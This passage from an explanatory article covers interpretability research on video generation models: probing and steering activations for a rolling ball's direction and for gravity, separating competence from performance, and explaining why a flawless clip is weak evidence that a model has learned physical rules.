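Researchers can test for this by steering, which means changing the activations during generation. Kneifl and colleagues chose seeds for which the ball rolled left. Then, during the noisiest part of sampling, they turned the activations partway towards the pattern their probe associated with rolling right. If the ball then rolled right, the change in activations must have been the cause, because the seed was the same.

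The ball reversed in some clips from each of the three models. Pushing the activations towards the leftward pattern instead never made a ball roll right, so the reversals were not just a result of disturbing the network. Changing only the prompt, to ask for a ball rolling right, reversed 30 per cent of the clips for Wan, 1.7 per cent for CogVideoX and 4 per cent for Open-Sora. Steering reversed more clips than the prompt did in every model, though it was least effective in Open-Sora.

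This is good evidence that the network uses this information, or at least that later layers respond to it. It doesn't show that the network obeys a physical law, because physical laws allow a ball to roll either left or right. Steering didn't work for gravity or any other quantity. Probes for those quantities were accurate only on averaged activations, and inserting a single averaged pattern everywhere had no useful effect. So the experiments show that gravity can be read from the averaged activations, but not that this information affects the generated motion.

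Esmati and colleagues tried a cruder intervention. They added noise to one layer at a time and measured how much their probes' plausibility scores for the resulting video fell. In WAN, noise in the early layers lowered the scores most, although the probes had worked best on later layers. However, noise in an early layer damages everything the rest of the network computes from it, including shapes and textures, so this test can't isolate the effect of physical information as steering can.

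### Missing knowledge or a failure to use it

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Wiedemer and colleagues apply this distinction to video models and argue that their test results are a lower bound on Veo 3's capabilities. Their symmetry puzzles provide some evidence for this, because the success rate on a single attempt differed between the best and worst prompts by 40 percentage points for one set of patterns and by 64 for another. The same network produced all these videos, so failure with the worst prompt didn't mean it lacked the ability.

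But if every failure can be blamed on the prompt, no result could count as evidence against the model. Performance can also overstate competence, for example when a language model has solved the puzzle first, or when researchers count one lucky success in 12 attempts as a pass.

A fairer test keeps the trained weights fixed and changes how the model is run. If a different prompt, seed or sampler reliably corrects the error, the network already had what it needed to produce the right output. FLUX.2-dev, for instance, drew some unusual scenes correctly only when Lei and colleagues described the key objects instead of naming them. Likewise, the network that rolled the ball left despite the prompt rolled it to the right when steered.

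An error that persists through all such changes is better evidence of missing knowledge, especially if a well-designed probe also fails to find that knowledge. It is not proof, because another prompt or a better probe might still succeed. Further training can't settle the matter either, because training that corrects the error may have taught the model something new or only made existing knowledge easier to use.

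Even "missing knowledge" can be too broad a description of a failure. For example, a model may make a ball fall as it would on Earth when a user asks for the Moon's gravity. Yet Kneifl and colleagues could read the strength of gravity from the activations of a closely related model when they gave it a clip of a ball in flight. Measuring an acceleration already in a clip is a different task from turning a number in a prompt into motion. Part of what is missing is probably the connection between these tasks, which extra training improved in PhysResponse.

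Each of these probes can show at most that a network represents the state of a scene, not that it applies the law that determines the next state. In both video studies, the network received a complete clip, at least in noisy form, so the correct motion was already in its input. The networks of Kang and colleagues received enough frames to work out a ball's speed and still continued unfamiliar motion incorrectly. Kneifl and colleagues say that they tested only the state.

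### Why a flawless clip proves little

A clip of a gymnast landing a perfect somersault does not show that the model understands how bodies move, either. A perfect denoiser would only copy its training clips, and the networks of Kang and colleagues would have looked reliable to a viewer who saw only balls moving at familiar speeds.

A clip is better evidence of whether a model has learned general rules or only imitates when the two kinds of model would perform very differently on the same request. Suppose that, on a familiar motion, a model with general rules gets 95 per cent of clips right and a model that only imitates gets 90 per cent right. The model with rules is then only 1.06 times as likely to produce a correct clip, so a correct clip is almost no evidence of rules. On an unfamiliar motion, the figures might be 80 and 10 per cent. The model with rules would then be eight times as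 likely to produce a correct clip, so a correct clip would be much stronger evidence.

With the same invented figures, the imitator gets familiar motions wrong twice as often as the model that has learned general rules (10 per cent of clips against 5), and unfamiliar motions wrong 4.5 times as often (90 per cent against 20). An extra hand on a photographer who is sitting still is therefore weaker evidence that a model hasn't learned general rules than a ball that changes speed to match the training videos, even though the hand looks much worse.

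These comparisons require checking each clip against its prompt, since a reversion can look flawless. They also require knowing which motions are unfamiliar to the model. Outsiders can't be sure that a particular somersault is new to Sora or Veo, so neither a perfect landing nor a detached head is strong evidence about whether the model has learned a general rule.
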